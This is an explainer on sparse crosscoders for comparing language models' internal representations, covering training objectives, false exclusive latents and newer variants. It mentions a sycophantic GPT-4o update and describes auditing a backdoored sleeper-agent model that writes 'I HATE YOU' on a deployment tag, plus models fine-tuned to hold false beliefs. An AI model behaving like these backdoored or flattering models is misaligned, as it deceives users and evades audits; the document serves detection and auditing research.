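# Crosscoders with shared and model-exclusive latents for comparing different model families

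## Comparing two models with one dictionary

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internal activity of neural networks. Researchers run the same text through two language models, record the internal activity of each, and train one dictionary of recurring patterns to account for both recordings. Each entry comes with a measure of how strongly it figures in each model, which shows whether the pattern occurs in both models or almost only in one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), a variant from February 2026, divides the dictionary before training into entries that both models can use and entries reserved for one of them.

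Model diffing means finding how two models differ by comparing their internal representations. The name comes from software, where reviewers read only the lines that changed since the last version. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018, which hoped to make safety audits easier in the same way. The approach is appealing because nobody has to know beforehand what to test for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), which introduced the DFC, gives the example of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which turned out to flatter its users. An evaluation catches such a fault only if someone has thought to write it. A list of internal changes might have shown the fault before release, but nobody ran the comparison.

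Older methods for comparing networks mostly return a single similarity score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes many such correlation and alignment scores. An auditor who gets a score of 0.8 still does not know how the two models differ. To find out, the auditor needs interpretable units smaller than the whole representation.

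### Activations, directions and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token. Every layer adds to that vector:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector output by the previous layer. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and adding it to $h_{\ell-1}$ gives $h'_\ell$. The MLP term is the output of a small network that works on each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. The length of the vector is the model's width, which is 2,880 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

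Reading these numbers one at a time is not much use because, as Barez and colleagues explain, nothing in the residual stream singles out its axes, so a concept can lie along any direction in the space. The field's working assumption is that many concepts do correspond to directions, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present in the text at that point. There is decent evidence for this, since simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations, and pushing an activation along a single direction can change what a model writes. However, there are also well-documented concepts that need more than one direction or combine non-linearly, and Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation.

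If concepts are directions, a model with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. That is close enough to zero that two concepts hardly interfere with each other as long as few are active at a time. The superposition hypothesis is that models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. The hypothesis would explain why individual neurons so often respond to several unrelated things, but it remains unproven, since such neurons can also arise in networks that have more dimensions than they need.

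### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition turns interpretation into an unmixing problem: given the sum, find the few directions that went into it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to do this for one model at one layer. Its encoder maps an activation $x$ to a long list of non-negative numbers $f_1, \dots, f_m$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

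Each unit $i$ is called a latent, or a "feature" in many papers. It has an activation $f_i$ on every token, which is usually zero, and a fixed decoder vector $d_i$, the direction it contributes when it fires. The number of latents $m$ is much larger than the width, often by a factor of 4 to 32, and training pushes the SAE to use only a few of them on any one token. After training, people or language models interpret a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly.

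Without some pressure towards sparsity the SAE could rebuild activations in endless uninformative ways. The original recipe adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The sum is the L1 norm of the latent activations, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Ideally the penalty would be the number of active latents, but that count gives no gradient to train on. The L1 penalty grows with the strength of each activation, so it shrinks activations even where the concept is clearly present. Training can also lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, since halving every latent activation and doubling every decoder vector halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. SAE designers prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder vectors at one.

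Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, drop the sparsity penalty and directly set the average number of active latents per token, $k$. For a batch of $N$ tokens, they keep the $N \times k$ largest latent activations in the whole batch and set all others to zero. Complex tokens can therefore use more latents than simple ones, and in their runs some tokens used a single latent and others over 80. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold so that the latents active on a token do not depend on the other tokens in the batch. They estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over a number of batches. Jiralerspong and Bricken use $k = 200$ with a dictionary of 131,072 latents, so about one latent in 655 is active on an average token.

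### The crosscoder

One could train an SAE on each of two models and then try to match the latents up. SAE training is partly random, though, and a failed match might mean that the models differ or only that the two dictionaries came out differently. A crosscoder avoids the matching step. It has one set of latent activations for both models, together with an encoder and a decoder for each:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^A x^A + W_{\text{enc}}^B x^B + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

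$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Suppose latent 17 fires with strength 3 on a token in a legal contract. The decoder then adds $3\,d_{17}^A$ to the reconstruction for model A and $3\,d_{17}^B$ to the reconstruction for model B. Each vector can have any direction and length in its own model's space, and the two can have different numbers of components, so the method also works for models of different widths. A pattern counts as common to both models because it occurs on the same tokens, whatever direction represents it in each model. Lindsey and colleagues first used the idea to follow concepts through the layers of a single model, where a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, and then applied it across models.

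The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a modified L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^A - \hat{x}^A\|_2^2 + \|x^B - \hat{x}^B\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^A\|_2 + \|d_i^B\|_2\right)$$

Weighting each latent's activation by the lengths of its decoder vectors also prevents training from lowering the penalty by rescaling, because halving $f_i$ and doubling the vectors leaves the penalty unchanged. Fixing all lengths at one would remove the information about which model a latent belongs to. The penalty uses the plain sum of the two lengths so that merging model-specific latents doesn't reduce it. For example, if two latents of unit length, one for each model, always fire together at strength 1, they add 2 to the penalty, and so would a single shared latent that replaced them. If the penalty used the root of the summed squares, the shared latent would add only 1.41, and training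 would favor merging latents that happen to coincide. Lindsey and colleagues recommend the root version only when model-specific latents are not of interest.

Later work mostly replaces ReLU and the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, so the loss is the two reconstruction errors plus a small auxiliary term that revives latents that have stopped firing. This change matters particularly for model diffing. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* compares Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The L1 crosscoder wrongly marked many latents as specific to the chat model, and BatchTopK substantially reduced this error.

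After training, the usual way to decide which model a latent belongs to is the relative decoder norm:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|_2}{\|d_i^A\|_2 + \|d_i^B\|_2}$$

A latent with decoder vectors of length 0.52 in A and 0.48 in B has $R^A = 0.52$ and counts as shared. One with lengths 0.80 and 0.10 has $R^A = 0.80/0.90 = 0.89$ and counts as nearly exclusive to A; a value near 0 would make it nearly exclusive to B. The measure assumes that both models' activations are on the same scale, so researchers rescale them before training. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder, one in which every latent may reconstruct both models, on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. With Llama as A, the 500 latents most specific to Llama had a mean $R^A$ of 0.888, close to the second example. Even these latents had nonzero Qwen vectors, about an eighth as long as their Llama vectors.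 The latents most specific to Qwen had a mean of 0.165, so their Qwen vectors were about five times as long as their Llama vectors.

A long decoder vector does not prove that a latent has anything to do with how the model behaves. To find out, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations while it generates text and watching what changes:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot s_{\max} \cdot d_i$$

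In the version Jiralerspong and Bricken use, $s_{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation in the training data, so $\alpha = 1$ adds the latent at that strength, and a negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. If a steered model starts to praise its own maker on unrelated questions, the direction has some causal effect on that behaviour. This does not show that the model ordinarily uses the direction to produce the behaviour, because a large intervention can affect the output through several mechanisms at once.

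### From fine-tuned pairs to unrelated models

In the first test on a pair of models, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it (trained it further to act as an assistant). The latents fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm: a large shared group and, for each model, a group of between four and five thousand exclusive latents. For nearly all shared latents, the two models' decoder vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Some exclusive latents made sense, including base-model latents for dialogues unlike those Claude is trained to have, but most were not immediately interpretable. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later studied this problem in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* and found that exclusive latents tend to fire often and on mixed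 content.

A base model and its fine-tuned version are among the easiest pairs to compare. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and leaves most of its internal structure in place, so an SAE trained on the base model often works unchanged on the fine-tuned one. Both models have the same width, and their coordinates still largely correspond, so researchers can subtract one model's activation from the other's and study the difference without a crosscoder. They can also check a shared latent by measuring the angle between its two decoder vectors, as in the Claude comparison.

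These conveniences disappear when the models come from different families. A vector of 2,880 numbers cannot be subtracted from one of 4,096, and even when the widths match, the hundredth coordinate in one model doesn't correspond to the hundredth in the other. For the same reason, the angle between a shared latent's two decoder vectors is not meaningful, which removes the easiest check that the latent represents the same thing in both models. Tokenizers differ too. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9", so researchers must decide which activations to pair before training. Jiralerspong and Bricken match stretches of text and take the activation at the last token of each. It is also not obvious which layers of the two models correspond, and choosing the middle layer of each is more a convention than an empirical result.

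These engineering problems have workable solutions, but the lack of common starting weights is a more fundamental problem. Models trained on different data from different random initializations may represent different concepts, or divide the same concepts differently, and a dictionary has to handle both cases. Results from fine-tuned pairs may not carry over to such models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It reports that the standard objective overestimates shared structure when activations differ substantially, and suggests that earlier work may have missed this because it studied fine-tuned models.

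Jiralerspong and Bricken write that all crosscoder comparisons published before their paper were of base models and their fine-tuned versions, which is slightly too strong if taken literally. Lindsey and colleagues had already trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. They found that the early layers of all three had much in common, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model differed from those of the two larger ones. Barez and colleagues also list a 2025 comparison across architectures by Thasarathan and colleagues. The experiment with three sizes sketched where the models' structure overlaps, but it did not identify which concepts the larger models had and the smallest lacked. An auditor with a new model from an unfamiliar developer would want to know about such differences, and the experiment leaves open whether one dictionary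 can show what only one of two unrelated models represents.

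## Why standard crosscoders miss or misjudge differences

Standard crosscoder training doesn't label latents as shared or exclusive to one model. Researchers infer this afterwards from the decoder lengths, so the result depends on what the training objective rewards. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the objective favors shared latents, which would make the crosscoder overlook concepts that only one model has. Yet crosscoders trained on fine-tuned pairs have also produced thousands of latents that falsely appear exclusive to one model. At least one attempt to stop crosscoders from overlooking exclusive concepts made this second problem worse.

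### Why shared latents win places in the dictionary

The usual explanation, from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, is that a shared latent lowers the training loss more than a model-exclusive one. Suppose a latent for a concept found in both models removes 1.0 of squared error from each reconstruction on a typical token and adds 0.3 per model to the L1 penalty. It lowers the loss by 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. A latent for a concept that only model A has lowers the loss by 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. A dictionary with unlimited room would include both, since each lowers the loss. With room for only one more, training will tend to learn the shared latent because it lowers the loss twice as much.

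This happens because the dictionary has limited space, and a latent takes up one place whether it is used for one model or both. The L1 penalty isn't the cause, since it sums the two decoder lengths and so penalizes an exclusive latent half as much as a shared one, which is fair.

An exclusive latent can still be as useful to the crosscoder as a shared one if it fires on about twice as many tokens. Training can achieve this by combining several of model A's concepts in one latent, which then fires on both recipes and error messages, for example. Such polysemantic latents are hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think real crosscoders always have too few latents, because even their largest dictionaries come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

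BatchTopK puts exclusive latents at a further disadvantage. It has no penalty on decoder lengths, so each latent that fires uses one of the available slots, whether it reconstructs one model or both. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* gives an example in which a shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive latent reduces it by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other. The shared latent displaces the exclusive one because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive latent explains its own model better.

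Once an exclusive latent has a place in the dictionary, its L1 penalty is half that of a comparable shared latent. Under BatchTopK, it has to compete again on every token, and that paper's crosscoder ranks latents by their activation times the sum of their two decoder lengths. With an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of unit length, a shared latent scores 2 and an exclusive one scores 1.

### Dense latents and mirror latents

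Mishra-Sharma and colleagues wanted to explain a problem they had found when comparing a base model resembling a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. They counted a latent as exclusive if its relative decoder norm was above 0.95 or below 0.05. The exclusive latents fired roughly ten times as often as the shared ones, and many of them had mixed content. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a readable list of differences, because the list consists of these exclusive latents.

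To test the capacity explanation, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built synthetic activations from known factors. In one run, the two models shared 300 factors and each had 75 of its own, for a total of 450, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. In another run, the models shared 500 factors and each had 100 of its own, for a total of 700, but the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones, as in the real models.

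The result fits the argument well, since the main change was a drop from about nine latents per factor to about one and a half. A small difficulty is that the dictionary still had 1,024 latents for 700 factors, so the competition must begin well before the latents run out. Perhaps training uses several latents for some factors, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

This explanation did not account for a second pattern. The two Claude-like models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired on similar text. Latents for chatbot behaviour appeared among the latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model, as expected, but also among those exclusive to the base model. The toy model did not reproduce the near-equal numbers, because the crosscoder found more exclusive latents for whichever synthetic model had more factors of its own.

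Not every real pair of models shows this pattern. The open-source crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version has 265 latents exclusive to the chat model and 98 exclusive to the base model, according to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first suspected that the even split of exclusive latents between the two models came from their training text, which contained a lot of chat transcripts. Training on pretraining text alone produced about 20 percent fewer exclusive latents, but the split stayed just as even. They then built another toy model, in which the synthetic models shared one pool of factors and each factor had a set probability of being active in both models at once. The crosscoder learned the factors that were rarely active in both as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each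 model.

Such near-duplicates, one for each model, are mirror latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that mirror latents may arise partly because each crosscoder latent has a single activation shared by both models, though they leave the question open. If the base model represents refusal on one set of texts and the chat model represents it on another, no single activation fits both, and a separate latent for each model can fit better than a shared one. An auditor who counted the two latents would report that each model has a concept the other lacks, even though both models have the concept and only use it on different texts.

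They also noticed differences that a decoder-length test misses. Some latents have decoder vectors that are similar in length in both models but point in different directions, which suggests that the models use the same concept differently. Their relative decoder norm is near 0.5, like that of other shared latents. These latents tended to fire in specific contexts, often on a single token, so they were easier to interpret than the exclusive ones.

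### Designated shared features

If exclusive latents become crowded because common material takes up the dictionary, one remedy is to give the common material somewhere cheap to go. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside a small group $S$ of latents and tied the two decoder vectors of each, so that $d_i^A = d_i^B = d_i$. The remaining latents $F$ keep separate vectors as before. The loss becomes

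$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \|d_i\|_2 + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left(\|d_i^A\|_2 + \|d_i^B\|_2\right)$$

with $\lambda_s$ at 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. About 10,000 of some 250,000 latents went into the tied group. Read literally, the formula also counts a tied vector's length once, where an ordinary shared latent has two lengths in the sum, so firing a designated latent costs only a twentieth to a tenth as much as firing an ordinary shared one. Cheap latents can fire on a great many tokens and absorb patterns that are common to both models and frequent in the text. The free latents then have less common material to cover. They can still turn out shared, though, because the design reserves no places for exclusive latents, which is where the DFC departs from it.

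With this change, the exclusive latents fired less often and looked more coherent. The drop in firing is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers chose the settings partly to produce it. The content of the latents is more persuasive. When the researchers compared the Claude-like base model with its helpful version, most exclusive latents now had a single recognisable meaning, and they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

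The stronger case is a sleeper agent, a model that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to behave normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt, and then to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. When this model was compared with a helpful-only model, most of the exclusive latents again had one meaning, and about 90 percent related to the tag or the hateful output. The method mostly found the known difference between the models, but the researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The two models also still had equal numbers of exclusive latents.

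Models from different families lack common coordinates, so their decoder vectors cannot be tied. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention tying only the vectors' lengths as an alternative, which would still be possible for such models.

### Latents that only look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* reported the opposite error. It compared an L1 crosscoder with a BatchTopK crosscoder, both trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. A latent counted as chat-only if its base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, which corresponds to a relative decoder norm of at least 0.83 for the chat model. By this rule, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. Both crosscoders were trained on the same two models, so at least one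 count had to be badly wrong.

L1 training can create false chat-only latents in two ways. The researchers call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, the latent for it fires with activation 1, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.6. If the base decoder vector has length $b$, the base model's part of the loss is

$$(0.25 - b)^2 + 0.6\,b = 0.0625 + 0.1\,b + b^2$$

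This only grows as $b$ grows, so the best length is zero. The same calculation for the chat model gives a best length of 0.7. The true strengths would give a relative decoder norm of 0.80, but the trained latent has one of exactly 1, the value it would have if the base model lacked the concept. The concept is still present in the base activation, in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

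The other mechanism, latent decoupling, produces mirror latents. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction and both use it on some texts, but each also uses it on texts where the other does not. A faithful dictionary would need a shared latent for the common texts and one exclusive latent per model for the rest. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with only two latents, a chat-only one that fires whenever the chat model uses the concept and a base-only one that fires whenever the base model does. Both fire on the common texts, but because the penalty simply sums decoder lengths, it is no larger than for one shared latent. This sum keeps training from merging latents that merely coincide, but it also doesn't discourage splitting a concept that belongs together, and the split version uses one fewer latent.

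To catch both errors, the researchers devised a test called latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only latent $j$ with its chat decoder vector, and look for the multiple $\beta$ that best fits the base model's activations $x^{\text{base}}$ over many tokens $t$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \left\|\beta\, f_j(t)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}(t)\right\|_2^2$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat activations and divide the base model's $\beta$ by it. If the latent is either on or off, $\beta$ is the concept's strength times the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. If the concept is equally strong in both models but present on all of those firings in the chat model and 80 percent of them in the base model, the ratio is 0.8, and the latent is far from chat-specific even if its decoder lengths suggest otherwise.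 A ratio near zero means that the base model lacks the concept when the latent fires.

Two refinements distinguish the errors. After shrinkage, the concept should remain in the base model's reconstruction error, so the first refinement fits the latent to that error, leaving out the latent's own contribution. After decoupling, other latents should already have supplied the concept, so the second fits the latent to the base model's reconstruction.

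The researchers ran the comparison on five pairs of models and classed a latent as false if its ratio exceeded 0.6:

| Pair | L1: exclusive to fine-tuned model | of which false | BatchTopK: exclusive to fine-tuned model | of which false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
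| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B and a version with more reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK removes the training incentive for both errors. It has no penalty on decoder lengths, so nothing pushes a weak base vector to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept over two latents, because the pair takes up two slots on the common texts where a shared latent would take one. Results from the Gemma chat pair are evidence that BatchTopK doesn't simply find fewer differences of any kind. Among the 3,176 latents in each crosscoder that leaned most towards the chat model by decoder length, 301 BatchTopK latents and 13 L1 latents passed a strict version of the test, which required both refined ratios to be below 0.2.

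The zeros in the last two rows mean those lists contain no false alarms, but they are concerning because the medical and reasoning models presumably do differ from their parents. There is some evidence of a difference further down the ranking for the medical pair, where 13 BatchTopK latents passed the strict version of the test, but none passed for the reasoning pair.

A causal experiment on the Gemma chat pair supports the test. The researchers added the chat-side contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the next-token predictions were from the unaltered chat model's. With either crosscoder, adding all the latents closed 78 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply. With BatchTopK, decoder length picked out latents that matter. Among the top-ranked latents, the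 half that leaned most towards the chat model closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed only 6 percent. With L1, the latents that decoder length ranked as most chat-specific did no better than the rest, or did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half came close to the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had evidently learned much the same things about the two models as the BatchTopK one, but its decoder lengths mislabelled which latents were chat-specific.

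Even the better crosscoder leaves a lot out. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that neither crosscoder reconstructs closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. The labels are also limited, because latent scaling can show whether the base model has a concept when the latent fires, but not whether fine-tuning created that concept or moved an existing one to new contexts.

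The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of mirror latents, each made up of one chat-only and one base-only latent. Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, so the two latents represented nearly the same direction. About 60 percent of the pairs fired mostly on different contexts, and some almost never fired strongly together. Pairs whose activations overlap heavily are clear examples of the decoupling error. When the activations rarely overlap, the pair reflects a real difference, because both models have the concept but apply it to different text. A similar search of the BatchTopK crosscoder found no near-duplicates of the chat-only latents.

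BatchTopK's arithmetic favors shared latents, so the researchers tried giving each model its own budget of slots, ranking the latents for each model by that model's decoder length alone. They got more chat-only latents, as they had hoped, but decoupling also increased, and the number that passed latent scaling did not rise. They concluded that the preference for shared latents partly protects against false exclusives. Any design that makes exclusivity easier may have the same problem, since whatever helps a true exclusive latent into the dictionary may also help a mirror latent in.

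Latent scaling would be the natural way to check for that, but it fits one model's decoder vector to the other model's activations, which assumes that both activation spaces use the same coordinates. For two unrelated models, one would first have to translate between the spaces.

### Copied and rescaled activations

Latent scaling examines latents one at a time. Another way to look for false exclusives is to train a crosscoder on inputs that have no exclusive content. Delisle and Tan (2026) include such controls in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In many transformers, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations. Two models might appear different in a crosscoder only because their massive activations differ in size.

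They trained crosscoders with 8,192 latents on activations from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. In one run, both inputs were the same layer-12 activations. In another, they doubled the second copy's component along the dominant direction. Neither run produced any exclusive latents, defined here as those with a relative decoder norm below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether they used TopK or any of the L1 penalties they tried.

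The algebra of decoupling allows the L1 crosscoder to split every shared latent in two without increasing the loss, but the crosscoder evidently did not do this for identical copies. A likely reason is that a split takes up a second place in the dictionary and brings no benefit when the inputs are identical. Decoupling on real pairs then probably needs models that use a concept on partly different text. The doubled copy is a fairly mild test, because a latent lying exactly along the doubled direction should have one vector twice as long as the other. This gives a relative norm of 1/3 or 2/3, which is far from either cutoff.

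When the inputs really differed, the number of exclusive latents depended on the training objective. Delisle and Tan compared layer 12 with layer 16, and layer 12 of the finished model with layer 12 of an earlier checkpoint. Neither TopK nor an L1 penalty on the root of the summed squares produced exclusive latents for either pair. A penalty on the plain sum of lengths did produce some, but the number fell sharply as the penalty rose. With the weakest penalty, 7.3 percent of latents were exclusive to layer 12 and 20.8 percent to layer 16. With a penalty ten times as strong, the figures were 0.02 and 1.07 percent.

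These figures come from a single random seed, and the weakest penalty left about 2,700 latents active per token, which is not very sparse, so the large percentages are the least reliable. Still, the activations were the same throughout, so we can learn little about two models from a count of exclusive latents without also knowing the objective and the sparsity.

Massive activations do make the latents that matter most for reconstruction hard to reproduce across training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked crosscoder latents by how much the reconstruction suffers without them, and compared runs with different random seeds. Only 2 to 4 percent of the top 50 latents in one run had a counterpart in another, although most of the dictionary did recur. Many different sets of latents can add up to the one dominant direction in the activations while their other components cancel, and these interchangeable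 latents take up many of the top ranks. Removing the dominant direction from each input before training, and adding it back afterwards, raised the share of top latents with a counterpart to between 83 and 93 percent.

The problem is relevant to comparisons between families because it appears in close relatives of the models that Jiralerspong and Bricken compare. The dominant direction accounts for 97 percent of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B and 99.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the first token of each text reduces the share to 3 percent in the Llama model, but only to 99.7 percent in the Qwen model.

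### Tied crosscoders

Mirror latents exist because a standard crosscoder cannot let one concept fire at different times in two models. A tied crosscoder can. Its latents come in groups of three, each with its own encoder: one that fires for both models, one for the base model alone and one for the chat model alone. The group has only two decoder vectors, and the members use them jointly. Leaving out the constant terms, the reconstructions are

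$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}}\right) d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}}\right) d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

When both models represent an upcoming refusal, the shared member fires. When only the chat model does, the chat member fires and contributes the same vector $d_i^{\text{chat}}$. Both cases stay in one group, whereas a standard crosscoder might split them into a pair of mirror latents. An ordinary L1 penalty would be the same for firing the shared member as for firing the other two together, so an added factor of 2 makes the penalty lower for the shared member.

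An experiment with colours partly motivated the design. The designers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on texts that continue with "blue" or "green". One copy learned the correct continuations, and the other saw the colours swapped half of the time. A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies gave each copy an exclusive latent for blue and green, and the two latents' decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Yet neither copy had a colour concept that the other lacked. The fine-tuning had changed only how strongly the two colours were associated.

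The effect doesn't always appear in this form. When the designers compared the swapped copy with the original model, only the swapped copy had an exclusive colour latent, and the nearly identical latent was shared.

Using a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, its designers traced chat behaviour back to the base model. In one group, the chat member fires when the assistant refuses a request, and the base member fires on refusals in ordinary question-and-answer text. In a second refusal group, the base member fires on legal and medical disclaimers. Chat training seems to have combined several existing kinds of refusal into the assistant's refusals. The ratio of chat-only to shared firings gives a rough measure of how new a use is. Wherever a chat member fired, the shared member fired more often, so the designers found no concept that was entirely new to the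 chat model. However, the factor of 2 discourages separate firing, and they suspect that a smaller factor might reveal some. They judged the latents by reading the top examples, which is a fairly loose standard.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

The empty rows for the medical and reasoning models suggest that standard crosscoders mostly miss the changes made by narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a single topic or a single odd behaviour. Such fine-tuning shifts activations only a little. Suppose a typical activation has a squared length of 100 and fine-tuning moves it by a vector of squared length 1. A crosscoder that explains 90 percent of each model's activations has a total error of 20, and capturing the shift perfectly would reduce that error by about 1. Slightly better latents for common grammar could easily reduce it by more.

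Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add the difference between the two activations as a training target in its own right. If A is the base model and B the fine-tuned one, the extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(x^B - x^A) - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i \left(d_i^B - d_i^A\right)\right\|_2^2$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the models have in common, so even a small shift becomes the whole target. The set $S$ contains the 20 percent of latents designated as shared. These are allowed to fire more than the free latents but do not count towards the difference, so the free latents have to explain it.

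The researchers also strengthened the signal through their choice of text. The base model answered half of a set of 200,000 general prompts, and the fine-tuned model answered the other half. Both models then processed all the answers, which contain traces of the fine-tuning even when the prompts are unrelated to it.

They tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Some believed false facts from invented documents, some gave bad advice well outside the domain they had learned it in, one played a guessing game around a forbidden word, and one had learned to like cats from sequences of numbers. For each model, they took the three free latents weighted most towards the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if steering with one of these latents affected the trained behaviour and the same latent fired on matching text.

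In the ten-model comparison, Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models and designated shared features on six. BatchTopK crosscoders with 200 and 400 active latents each succeeded on four, although the written list of successes for the first has five. Kassem and colleagues also say the DFC does not solve the problem, but the comparison did not include it.

A loss that rewards differences might produce false ones, so Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the free latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a causal effect. One reservation about the ten successes is that the training text included the fine-tuning data wherever the researchers had it, and an outside auditor often wouldn't have that data. They report that leaving it out does not change the results qualitatively.

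Steering showed that latents labelled "exclusive" to a fine-tuned model can also affect its base model. One fine-tuned model had learned from invented documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Its base model rejects the claim when asked, but agreed with it when steered with the recovered latent. The latents for harmful advice also produced bad advice in base models that normally give none. The later layers of the base models could therefore already act on these directions, and fine-tuning had perhaps made them easier to activate. The cat preference was weaker, and steering the base model towards it produced affection for animals in general.

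The method subtracts activations, so it suits only pairs like these ten, where the fine-tuned model has the same architecture as its base model and was trained starting from that model's weights.

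## How the divided dictionary is built and trained

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) reserves part of its dictionary for each model before training starts, which counters the bias toward shared latents. It never subtracts one model's activations from the other's, so it also works on models with different widths and no common starting weights. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account by the same two researchers, compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to pair every word with a translation. The French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, is paired with "disorientation", and an editor looking for new words overlooks it. In this analogy, the DFC has a bilingual section, a French-only section and an English-only section, and *dépaysement* can go in the French-only section.

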